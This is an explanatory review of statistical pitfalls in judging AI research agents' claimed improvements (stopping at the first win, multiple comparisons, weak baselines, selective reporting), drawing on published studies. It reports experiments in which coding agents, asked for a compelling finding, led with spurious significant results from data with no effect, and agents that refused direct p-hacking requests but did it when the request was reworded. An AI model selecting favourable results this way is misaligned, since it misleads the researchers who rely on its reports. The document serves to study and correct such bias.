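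Shawn tried this with small Qwen models that revised their own instructions for maths problems when no real gain was available. When the models kept every change that raised the score, they accepted 13 to 21 changes per search, and 72 to 100% of those showed no improvement on a separate test. With the betting rule, they accepted fewer than one change per search on average. However, the guarantee covers only one variant at a time, so twenty worthless variants that each have a 5% chance of passing still produce at least one false success 64% of the time, as in the table.

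*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that Bayesian decision theory can handle the choice of when to stop more naturally than conventional tests can, if someone specifies the model. Readers of Suwannik's paper don't have the run records they would need to do this.

### How many of the successes are real

Some of the agent's variants are probably better than the baseline, so the eleven successes may include both real and false ones. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) gives formulas for this case and illustrates them with invented figures. In its example, 20% of variants are real improvements, and a test accepts 90% of those and 5% of the others. Each run then has an 18% chance of producing a true success (0.2 × 0.9) and a 4% chance of producing a false one (0.8 × 0.05). The share of successes that are real is 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%, whatever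 the limit on runs, because a higher limit makes true and false successes more common in the same proportion.

With these figures and twenty runs per experiment, there would be a 93% chance that all eleven experiments succeeded, but on average two of the successes would be false. If the test instead accepted half of the worthless variants, as happens when a variant only has to beat the baseline's average, all eleven experiments would succeed almost every time, but only 31% of the successes would be real.

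### A win by a small margin

Stopping at the first success inflates the size of the gain less than it inflates the count of successes. If a worthless variant's scores follow a bell curve centered on the target, the winning scores are the upper half of that curve, and they average √(2/π), or about 0.80, noise units above the target. An agent that always made twenty runs and reported the best would show an average gain of 1.87 noise units. With noise of 0.5 points, the average gain is 0.40 points when the agent stops at the first success and 0.93 points when it reports the best of twenty. When the target is harder to reach, the average winning margin is smaller, as the last column of the table shows.

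The error can be larger than the apparent gain, because a harmful change is accepted only when noise outweighs the harm. In one example from Hu and Tang, a change lowers the true score by one noise unit. If it is accepted, its measured gain is on average 1.53 units too high, so it appears to raise the score by about 0.53 units. Hu and Tang compared predictions of this kind with 72 changes accepted in the first round of their searches. With 16 test questions, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high on average, close to the predicted 9.0. The predictions for some individual settings were several points off.

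Suwannik noticed that the agent stopped at the first improvement, even a marginal one. An agent following this rule would do that whether or not the gains were real. Four experiments were reported without the size of the improvement, so readers cannot tell whether those improvements were marginal or large.

### One baseline or eleven

Suppose a researcher runs a baseline once and then scores eleven variants that are all exactly as good. Each of the twelve scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability that all eleven variants beat the baseline is 1 in 12, or 8.3%. This is about 170 times the probability of getting eleven heads in eleven coin flips, because one unlucky baseline run makes every comparison easier.

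That calculation applies to eleven tries against one baseline, but each of Suwannik's eleven algorithms had its own baseline. An unlucky score for one published method does not make success more likely in the other ten experiments, so the 1 in 12 figure does not apply to the study as a whole.

The runs within one experiment do share a target, but the agent needs only one win, so the effect is the opposite. If the target is a single noisy run of an equally good program, the agent fails only when that run beats all 20 of the agent's runs. It succeeds with probability 20/21, and all eleven experiments succeed with probability (20/21)¹¹, or 58%. If each published score were instead the best of five runs, the probability would be 20/25 for one experiment and 8.6% for all eleven. Lucky published scores therefore make eleven successes by chance less likely.

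### Targets picked for being beatable

The agent could choose its target, and the prompt told it to look for "clear potential for improvement". A published result can look improvable because the method is weak there or because the published run was unlucky. If a paper has fifty results that, on a common scale, differ only through noise, and the agent picks the weakest, a single new run of the unchanged published program will beat it with probability 50/51, or 98%. Results in real papers also differ for reasons other than noise, which makes the effect smaller, but the instruction still raises p.

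Suwannik's preference for papers with fast, public code probably raised the rate of real successes too. Even if all eleven gains were real, the true success rate among papers chosen this way could plausibly be as low as 76%, since a rate that low would still produce eleven successes out of eleven about 5% of the time.

Experiments dropped before the count began would matter more. An agent that succeeds half the time needs about 22 experiments to produce eleven successes, and leaving out the failures would make its record look perfect. Nothing in Suwannik's paper suggests that this happened, but Suwannik doesn't say how many papers were considered or whether any sessions were abandoned. Suwannik does say that the ambiguous prompt led to the wrong target in at least two experiments, and correcting a target gives the agent more chances to succeed.

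### One agent, one prompt, one supervisor

Multiplying eleven probabilities together requires the experiments to be independent. Here, the same agent wrote and scored the programs, and the same person reviewed them. If the agent tended to include data-loading time in the baseline's runtime but not in that of its own programs, several of the speed-ups would be too large for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes worthless variants win everywhere, the chance that eleven worthless variants would all appear to succeed is at least 10%, and the same would be true of a hundred.

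*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never managed the task they were meant for. More passes of the same kind would not have helped. The paper also reviews 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving, meaning that their improvements help them make more. Only 22% of the studies tested the results of two or more reruns of the whole process.

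Working in eleven fields gave Suwannik some protection against error, since a mistake peculiar to graph data cannot affect a runtime in bioinformatics. But the stopping rule applied to every experiment, and Suwannik accepted the agent's own figures in all of them.

### When a record looks too good

A perfect record can be suspicious even if every gain is real, because a better method sometimes loses a noisy comparison. If each of eleven real improvements has an 80% chance of being detected, experiments will detect 8.8 of them on average and all eleven only 8.6% of the time.

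Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2007), in *An exploratory test for an excess of significant findings*, built a test on this idea. They estimate each published study's power, the probability that a study of that size would find a statistically significant result if the assumed effect is real. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of successes. If the actual number is much higher, researchers may have left out failures or adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. Ioannidis and Trikalinos found a clear or possible excess in six of eight large collections of clinical trials.

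In *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014) applied a version of the test to single articles. They multiplied the estimated success probabilities of an article's experiments and flagged the article if the product was below 0.1. In their worked example, five experiments with probabilities between 0.32 and 0.52 give a product of 0.018. They flagged 15 of the 18 articles that had at least four experiments and enough detail. They stress that a flag means the evidence for an article's theory is weaker than it looks, not that the theory is wrong. Eleven successes with a probability of 80% each would also be flagged.

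The psychologist Richard Morey objected in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (2015) that the expected number of successes depends on when researchers decide to stop. In a follow-up, *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis* (2015), he simulated a million researchers who each repeat an experiment with 50% power until it fails and publish every result. The formula predicts an average of 2.5 failures per set of five experiments, but every set of five contained exactly one. Gregory Francis replied that half of all the simulated experiments failed, as the formula predicts, and that looking only at sets of five ignores the rest. Both are right about the numbers but disagree about which experiments to count.

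The same choice arises with Suwannik's results. If each experiment continues until its first success, this stopping rule produces a perfect record given enough runs. The share of successful runs would be more informative. It was apparently 1 in 38 in graph learning, but it is unknown for the other ten experiments.

Uri Simonsohn complained in *It Does Not Follow* (2012) that Francis's earlier critiques of individual papers were cherry-picked. This complaint applies less to the study of *Science*, because it covers every eligible article from eight years. But a reader who tests Suwannik's paper because eleven out of eleven looks striking is open to the same complaint. The test also has little power when there are few significant results, according to *A test for reporting bias in trial networks*.

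Adding an honestly reported success can even make a record look worse. One of the flagged articles, on how primates perceive actions, had a success probability of 0.051. After a successful replication it fell to 0.031, because the series had one more success and still no failures. So the 8.6% is a good reason to ask Suwannik for the failed runs, but it is not evidence that Suwannik hid any experiments.

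### Gains too large for luck

Some gains survive a rerun even after a long search. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), an agent system tried 44 candidates on a classification task, and the best had an F1 of 60.2 against a starting score of 56.1. The best candidate's score varied by about 1.7 points in later reruns. With that much noise, the best of 44 worthless candidates would show a gain of about 3.7 points, so the measured gain of 4.1 was weak evidence by itself. But when the researchers reran the unchanged winner on five new seeds, it averaged 61.6 and never scored below 59.9, so luck in picking the winner doesn't explain the gain.

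Selection hardly matters for the largest speed-ups. If timings vary by 5%, the best of a hundred equally fast programs will look only about 13% faster than average. If someone ran the old and new programs on the same machine, confirmed that the new one's output was correct and measured even a hundredfold difference, that single result would be better evidence of an improvement than eleven successes out of eleven. Nobody has published such a check for Suwannik's speed-ups, and the main doubt about them is whether the baseline was slower than it needed to be.

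## Weak and under-tuned baselines

In the invented document example, 2.0 of the 5.0 claimed points came from putting less effort into the baseline than into the new program. Repeating the experiment with new seeds and new documents would not expose those two points, because the old program would again average about 80% and lose by the same margin. Unlike a lucky result, which fades on fresh data, an advantage from unequal effort disappears only when both methods get the same effort.

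Much of this effort is tuning, which means trying different values for the settings that a program leaves to its user. A typical setting is the learning rate, which controls how much a learning program changes after each mistake. The tuning budget is the number of settings someone tries, or the computing time they use to try them. A baseline can also be weak for reasons unrelated to its settings, such as being written in a slow language.

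### Three versions of the same baseline

To compare a new method with an old one, researchers can copy the old method's score from its paper, rerun its original code on their own machine, or retune it with the same budget as the new one. This choice can greatly change the result. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, measured this effect for Optimize Any Topology, a neural model that decides where to place material so that a structure is stiff. The classical alternative improves a design in steps, recalculating at each one how the design bends under load.

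| What the neural model competes with | Its speed-up |
|---|---|
| The classical program, using the times in the original paper | 134× |
| The same program, with both methods rerun on one workstation | 78.6× |
| The same classical algorithm with a faster equation solver | 18.6× |
| The faster version, timed only until its design is as good as the neural model's | 3.47× |

The last comparison favors the classical program, because Yang and Wang identified the matching point after the runs had finished, and a user would not know when to stop. Under the rule they had fixed in advance, which compared stiffness but ignored how much material a design used, the speed-up was 1.72×. The neural model was faster in both comparisons, but by far less than a factor of 134.

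Copying a baseline's score from a paper leaves almost all the conditions of the comparison uncontrolled. *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines* (2023) lists hardware, programming language, compiler settings and the programmer's skill among the things that change a runtime. Some researchers try to correct for hardware by multiplying published runtimes by a conversion factor, but the right factor may differ between algorithms. In *Empirical Algorithmics* (2014), the algorithm BBMC was typically twice as fast as MCSa on one computer and slower more often than not on another. With both programs in C++, moving to the faster computer cut MCSa's runtime to 29% of its original value and BBMC's to 14%.

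A model's measured accuracy can also depend on the hardware and the evaluation program. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same language model on five computer clusters, and its score on a set of maths competition problems varied by up to 8%. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with a different one on the same hardware.

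Rerunning the authors' code on one machine removes many of these differences, but it doesn't show whether the settings suit the new dataset or whether the code is the version the paper describes. Suwannik raises the latter doubt about one of the eleven algorithms. Yang and Wang abandoned one planned comparison because their version of the classical program matched only 57 of 100 stored results to within 1%, short of the 95 they had required.

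The two programs may also be set to different levels of accuracy. Many programs repeat a calculation until the remaining error falls below a tolerance, and a stricter tolerance takes longer to reach. If the old program stops at an error of one in a million and the new one at one in a thousand, part of the speed-up comes from the looser tolerance.

A speedup measured carefully on one machine may not hold on another. *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026) reports a small pilot study in which language models tuned the software that runs other language models. One configuration made a task 1.174 times as fast on one machine but only 1.0049 times as fast on another of the same hardware model. Chen also shows that the speedup depends heavily on which earlier code is used as the baseline. The best version of one small program was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft but only 2.03 times as fast as the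 version the search started from.

Retuning both methods with an equal budget is the strictest of the three comparisons, but researchers still have to choose the budget's unit. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, gives every model the same number of hours, so researchers can test fewer settings for a slow model. The choice of unit can also change which method wins. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares two optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's internal numbers during training. Muon beat the standard AdamW in every main comparison when both trained on the same amount of data. When both trained for the same amount of time, Muon led on image models and AdamW led on language models, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of the training time.

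An agent's search is even harder to match when tuning a baseline. If the agent rewrites its program twenty times and the baseline is tested with twenty values of one setting, both get twenty tries, but the agent has far more ways to improve its program.

### Twenty settings against one

Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of each varies across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of s. The scores follow a bell curve and contain no noise, so a setting that does well once does equally well every time. A researcher tries n settings of the new method and m of the old one, then compares the best of each. The expected advantage of the new method is

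(κ(n) − κ(m)) · s

where κ(n) is the expected highest of n draws, as before. The new method wins whenever the best of all n + m settings is one of its own, which has probability n / (n + m).

| Settings tried for the old method (the new method gets twenty) | Expected false advantage | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87s | 95% |
| 2 | 1.30s | 91% |
| 5 | 0.70s | 80% |
| 10 | 0.33s | 67% |
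| 20 | 0 | 50% |

If s is one percentage point, trying twenty settings of the new method and only one of the old gives the new method a false advantage of 1.87 points. Trying five settings of the old method would remove more than 60% of that advantage, so even a little retuning is worth doing.

The factor of 1.87 also appeared in the calculation for twenty worthless variants, but those differences were noise that a rerun would have removed. Real searches contain both noise and true differences between settings. If true scores vary by 1.0 point across settings and the noise is 0.5 points, the best of twenty settings appears to beat a typical single setting by 2.09 points. Reruns on fresh data remove 0.42 points and leave 1.67. A researcher who checked only for luck would conclude that the new method is 1.67 points better, although the two methods are equally good.

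The calculation exaggerates the problem if the old method's published settings were already well tuned. But they were tuned for the original data, and if an agent uses another dataset, they may be little better than a random choice. Scores may also cluster just below a ceiling instead of following a bell curve. In that case, trying twenty settings instead of five makes less difference, but a single bad setting can lower the score more.

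### Old methods that caught up

Researchers have found weak baselines in many areas of machine learning, often by tuning an old method properly. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis and colleagues (2017) properly tuned the LSTM, then a standard network for processing text, and found that it outperformed newer designs whose apparent advantage had come from being tuned more carefully.

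*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that learns to produce images. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts, and none consistently beat one of the original designs.

Recommender systems, which suggest products or films, have a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods often beat six of those seven. In a longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), simple methods beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

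### Fluid equations: 60 weak baselines in 76 papers

The most detailed study of weak baselines is McGreivy and Hakim's *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Standard programs solve these equations on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim examined how often these researchers had compared their networks with a strong standard method.

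McGreivy and Hakim searched the publications of 258 researchers in the field and the papers that cited two well-known articles, up to April 2023. They found 358 candidates and kept the 82 that used machine learning on a fluid equation and compared its speed, or a stand-in for speed, with that of a standard method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique already known to be slower than standard methods for this purpose. Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported losing to it, and two reported similar or mixed results.

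They then applied two rules to the main claim of each of the 76 papers:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Many papers timed the very accurate program that had produced the training data against a less accurate network. The standard program could also have run faster on a coarser grid, so a comparison of this kind could make a method look far faster than itself.
2. Compare with an efficient standard method. The best method for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one, and choosing it takes expertise.

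McGreivy and Hakim counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. Even so, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, two more were doubtful, and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains, so a large speed-up in this field was a reason to suspect the baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method won seven of them. Some of the changes were dramatic:

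| Machine learning method | Original result | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier Neural Operator | 1,000× faster | 7× faster |
| DeepONet | 24× faster | 10× slower |
| Learned fluid simulation by Kochkov and colleagues | 80× faster | Slightly slower |
| Solver for Poisson's equation by Tang and colleagues | 12× faster | 35–500× slower |

The Fourier Neural Operator kept a real advantage, although it ran on a GPU while the standard method ran on a laptop CPU. Most of the ten papers were highly cited and studied simple problems, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

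The 79% depends on McGreivy and Hakim's judgement of which standard methods are efficient. They emailed every paper's authors and received 15 replies, six of them disagreeing. They changed six of their 76 entries because of the replies. The study also covers only fluid equations, and researchers in other fields may use stronger baselines.

### Missing defeats

Weak baselines make gains look larger than they are, and selective reporting leaves out the losses. McGreivy and Hakim looked for signs of selective reporting in the abstracts of 232 papers on machine learning for partial differential equations. They found only positive results in 220 abstracts (94.8%), both positive and negative results in 12, and only negative results in none. Three papers in their main review reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and with a stronger one later in the text.

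The same study used physics-informed networks as a natural experiment. It examined 60 papers whose authors must have known that their networks were slower than the standard method, because they had run that method themselves to check accuracy. Only 8% of these papers mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim included papers in the group of 76 only if they compared speed somewhere, but didn't require this of the other 60. Seven of the 60 reported relative speed, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, a share close to the 80% in the other group. The other 53 left out a comparison that would have been unfavourable. That figure is more informative, although some authors may have thought the comparison too well known to mention.

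### What remains after equal tuning

AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for training large language models. Researchers have proposed many replacements, often claiming they are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimizer separately before comparing ten alternatives with AdamW. Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, so one badly chosen setting could account for an entire claimed gain.

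Using the same settings for both optimizers would have been unfair. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, worked best at about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned the settings for each optimizer one at a time, trying every value on a list and keeping any clear improvement, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did this fully only for smaller models. For medium-sized models they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for the largest they predicted the values from a fitted formula.

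After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the speedup was about 1.1 times. The 1.4-times speedup claimed for Soap, one of the few optimizers whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately, was among the closest to the new measurements.

The gains were small but real, and later work has achieved larger ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a new variant of Muon trained 1.2-billion-parameter models 20–30% more efficiently than AdamW under a setup adopted from Wen and colleagues. The advantage grew with longer training.

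Equal tuning removed nearly all the difference between versions of LoRA, a method for adapting a language model to a task by training a small number of added parameters. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on improved versions and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the original and nine newer versions over a wide range of settings, and the best scores were within 1–2% of each other. One newer version needed a learning rate about ten times different from the original's, so a test at a single rate would have favoured whichever method that rate suited. In a separate comparison, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), the original LoRA scored highest on a set of school maths problems when tuned.

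Hochlehnert and colleagues retested small language models that researchers had trained to reason better about maths, mostly with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The original comparisons were unequal because researchers had tested the models with different software, settings and numbers of repeats. Hochlehnert and colleagues used one setup, with the best settings for each model and ten seeds for the smallest tests. Researchers had reported gains of 10–15% for the Open-RS models, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement over the model they were trained from. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, improved robustly, as did models trained on worked solutions from stronger models.

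The starting model can also be the wrong baseline. One method raised a model's score on a 500-problem maths test from 64.3% to 79.4%, a large and repeatable gain. But the model's developer already offered a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%.

Some speed-ups survive when the baseline gets equal effort. Yang and Wang selected another graph-based neural method for detailed testing and found that it took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as an efficient classical program to reach the same quality. They also tested code from six randomly sampled papers and were able to complete four of the comparisons. Two methods kept their advantage over the papers' own classical programs, one advantage shrank, and one reversed.

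Readers may be unable to predict how a retest would turn out. Yang and Wang had language models examine 28 papers that claimed a speed-up in this field. Fifteen of them did not include enough information to judge whether the classical program was efficient.

### Baselines that an agent can build

Agents can also build the missing baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers that each presented a new deep learning method in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* or a related journal. They asked Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, for a reasonable baseline five times per task. Each time, it had one attempt, 30 minutes of running time and no pretrained models.

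The median baseline scored 0.955 on a scale where 0 is a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average, and 1 is the published method. In 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical attempt equalled or beat the published score. The comparison is imperfect because some tasks could not be reconstructed exactly and the instructions usually stated the published score, but the model could not access the test labels.

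A single attempt matched or beat the published score in a third of these papers, which makes eleven wins less surprising. Suwannik's agent could choose its target and was allowed twenty runs per experiment, though in one case it made 38. Ellington and colleagues used a newer model and different tasks, so the share could be higher or lower for Suwannik's algorithms.

Researchers who build agent systems have also used weak baselines to evaluate them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared systems that use language models to improve programs over many generations with two much simpler ways of using a language model. The simpler methods did as well or better in every area tested, including mathematical bounds and machine learning competitions. A complex search may therefore find a real improvement even if its complexity contributed nothing.

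Tuning doesn't explain all of agents' gains, though. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents tried to improve existing methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. Ten of the baselines had already been tuned in the original papers. The researchers also ran the same agent with the same computers and 12-hour limit, but allowed it only to adjust settings. This restricted agent recovered a small part of the gain and did worse than the unrestricted one on every benchmark in the comparison, so most of the improvement there must have come from other changes to the methods. Suwannik's study lacks this kind of control.

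### When unequal effort is reasonable

Researchers have good reasons not to retune every baseline. Wen and colleagues needed a three-stage procedure because a full search took too much compute for larger models, and Lee and colleagues also point out how much compute it takes to tune each method separately. A small research group may not have enough. Compute is a weaker reason not to retune Suwannik's algorithms, which were chosen partly because most of them run in under 30 seconds. Trying twenty settings of such a program would take about ten minutes.

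Another defence is that many people run programs with the default settings. For them, the default is the right baseline, and a tuned one would understate their gain. Chen's pilot study found that tuning made one system for running language models 1.26 to 1.28 times as fast as it was with its default settings, while another gained only 1%. Users of the first system would benefit from the new settings even without a new algorithm. A method that works well without tuning also saves its users effort, and *When Does Muon Actually Win?* counts less tuning as a form of efficiency.

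Whether a speed-up is worth having also depends on what it cost to find. McGreivy and Hakim recommend calculating how often someone must use a new solver before it repays the cost of developing it. If development takes C seconds, the old program takes t seconds per use and the new one is s times as fast, the number of uses is

N = C / (t · (1 − 1/s))

If an agent searches for eight hours and makes a 30-second program twice as fast, the program must run 1,920 times to save as much time as the search took. If the speed-up over a well-tuned baseline is only 1.1 times, it must run 10,560 times. For the neural model in Yang and Wang's main example, it could take up to 5.3 million designs to make up for the training and the data.

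These defences support a claim such as "faster than the program with its default settings", but not the claim that a new algorithm is better, because the old algorithm might have gained just as much from the same tuning effort. Researchers can avoid confusing the two claims by reporting the gain over both the default and the tuned baseline and attributing the difference to tuning. Suwannik attributes four of the eleven gains to a new algorithm but does not describe retuning the published method for any of them.

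## Experiments on whether agents select favourable results

The earlier calculations show how much selection can inflate a score, but not whether agents select favourable results. Readers cannot tell from Suwannik's paper without the run-by-run files, but other researchers have built experiments in which they know the right answer, usually because they made the data themselves. Most of these experiments test how agents look for an effect in a dataset, not how they improve algorithms.

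### Trials with nothing to find

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes such as earnings, debt and health, each recorded after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers gave a coding agent the data and told it in the prompt that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The agent could compare any outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants, but it had to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

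Researchers usually call a finding significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. An analysis fixed in advance would therefore be significant in about 5% of these trials. The four agents led their reports with a significant finding in 54% to 98% of the trials.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Tests the agent counted (median) | Agent applied a correction for many tests | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
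|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% | 35% |

The last three columns cover only the reports that led with a significant finding. When there are no real effects, 90 independent tests have a 99% chance of producing at least one significant result. The agents' tests overlapped, so the true chance was lower, but the agents still had plenty of false findings to choose from. The two Claude models counted the most tests and led with a significant result least often, so the length of the search doesn't explain the difference between models.

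In a companion experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues took programs written by GPT-6-Luna and ran them on new datasets without an effect. The results were significant in 4.1% to 5.9% of these datasets, about the rate expected by chance, so the analyses themselves worked properly. The excess of significant findings in the agents' reports came from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

Simulated data may look artificial to an agent, so the researchers also used data from three published studies, which covered a workplace wellness scheme, an information video for working mothers and consumers' ethical choices. They shuffled the record of who had received the treatment, or invented a treatment that nobody had received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these 102 datasets.

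### Why the agents' own corrections fail

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for running many tests, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Three of the four agents applied this or a similar correction to nearly all their significant findings without being told to. But they never returned the corrected p-value as their finding, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave it in the opening. More than half of the Claude models' reports of significant findings included a written caveat near the top that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance, compared with 1% of GPT-6-Luna's.

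The number of tests an agent runs depends on the data, so putting the corrected p-value first would not solve the problem. Gunsilius and colleagues showed this with data from a 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, with restaurants in Pennsylvania, where it had not. GPT-6.1-Sol found that employment had risen in New Jersey, with a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 tests and corrected the p-value to 0.70. It counted between 6 and 194 tests on random parts of the same data, and between 12 and 1,252 on 200 versions with shuffled state labels.

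A Bonferroni correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis the agent might report on any version of the data. The agent's list of 26 tests was too short, since the agents reported 129 different analyses across the reruns. Correcting for those 26 was still enough to make the finding non-significant, and correcting for 38 or more would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

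The corrections can also hide real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol chose the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 findings. A correction based on how the agent actually chose this analysis kept 39.

### Rerunning the agent to correct a p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues measure selection directly, by restarting the agent on other versions of the data and seeing whether it makes the same choice. Their method has five steps:

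1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only the chosen analysis.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the saved program on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is at or below the original one.
3. They restart the agent, with the original prompt and no memory, on favourable and other subsamples. They record how often it picks the same analysis, meaning the same statistical model and the same hypothesis, whatever the code looks like.
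4. They divide the rate at which it picks the analysis on favourable subsamples by the overall rate. The result is the selection multiplier, λ.
5. They multiply the original p-value by λ.

If u is the original p-value, a₁ the rate on favourable subsamples and a₀ the rate on the others, then

λ = a₁ / (u · a₁ + (1 − u) · a₀)

corrected p-value = u · λ

The denominator, the overall rate, gives favourable datasets a weight of u because a p-value of u or less occurs with probability u when there is no effect. By Bayes' rule, u · λ is then the probability of such a p-value among the datasets on which the agent picks this analysis. A p-value that allows for selection should equal this probability.

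In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6-Luna's original p-value was 0.0252. It picked the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so λ is 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072), or 1.72. Multiplying the original p-value by λ gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. Its upper confidence limit is 0.052, so the finding is no longer clearly significant. If the two rates had been equal, λ would have been 1, leaving the p-value unchanged. If the agent had picked the analysis only on favourable subsamples, the corrected p-value would have been 1.

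The correction worked well in the trials without effects, reducing GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1% in the simulated trials and from 97% to 5.9% in the real data. Part of the reduction arises because the method, by convention, treats a result as not significant if the agent never picks its original analysis again, which happened in 19 of 99 simulated trials. The corrected test also misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect in 50% of trials and the fixed test in 79%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%.

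The method has demanding assumptions. Nobody may change the prompt after seeing results, and the people or firms in the data must be independent of each other, which excludes time series. The chosen analysis must give a valid p-value when fixed in advance, and the agent must choose it reasonably often. The agent's tendency to favour significant results must also be about the same on a subsample as on the full data. Finally, the agent must describe its own analysis truthfully, an assumption the researchers call "Trust your agent", because the method can correct for selection but cannot detect a false description.

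It also takes a lot of computing time. Gunsilius and colleagues restarted the agent 640 times for each simulated trial and 3,000 times for the minimum-wage data. The agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

A claim such as "6.4 times faster" has no p-value to correct. The method relies on knowing that, when there is no effect, the chance of a p-value of u or less is u. There is no such known value for the chance that a worthless program looks 6.4 times faster, which depends on the machine, the noise and the baseline. An agent that writes new code each time may also never produce the same program twice. In principle, someone could time both programs on many independent problems, compute a p-value for the difference and apply the correction. But if each search takes up to a working day, as Suwannik's did, hundreds of restarts would take far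 more time than testing the chosen program again on new problems. Economists need the method more because they cannot survey the restaurants of 1992 again.

### How the request changes the result

The multiplier also makes it possible to compare selection across requests and agents:

| Request | Data | Agent | Selection multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compelling, defensible finding | Simulated trials, no effects | GPT-6-Luna | 19 (median) |
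| One compelling, defensible finding | Real studies, no effects | GPT-6-Luna | 15 (median) |
| The most compelling finding for a policy meeting | Survey on immigration and welfare | GPT-6-Luna | 2.42 |
| The most statistically compelling finding | Minimum-wage study | GPT-6-Luna | 1.72 |
| The most statistically compelling finding | Minimum-wage study | GPT-6.1-Terra | 1.79 |
| The most statistically compelling finding | Minimum-wage study | GPT-6.1-Sol | 1.98 |
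| The most statistically compelling finding | Minimum-wage study | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.00 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not select favourable results in the minimum-wage study. It picked the same analysis on about 90% of subsamples, whether or not the result was favourable, and in 97% of reruns it declined to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. It sometimes recognised the data, and named Card and Krueger in 19% of sessions. When the researchers disguised the data, it named them in only 11%, and the multiplier was still only 1.01, so recognition is probably not the main reason it didn't select. But the same model led with a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, where the request sounded more innocent.

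According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), Samuel Asher and colleagues saw a similar contrast in two coding agents earlier that year. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, on the grounds that this would be scientific misconduct, but searched for such results when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty.

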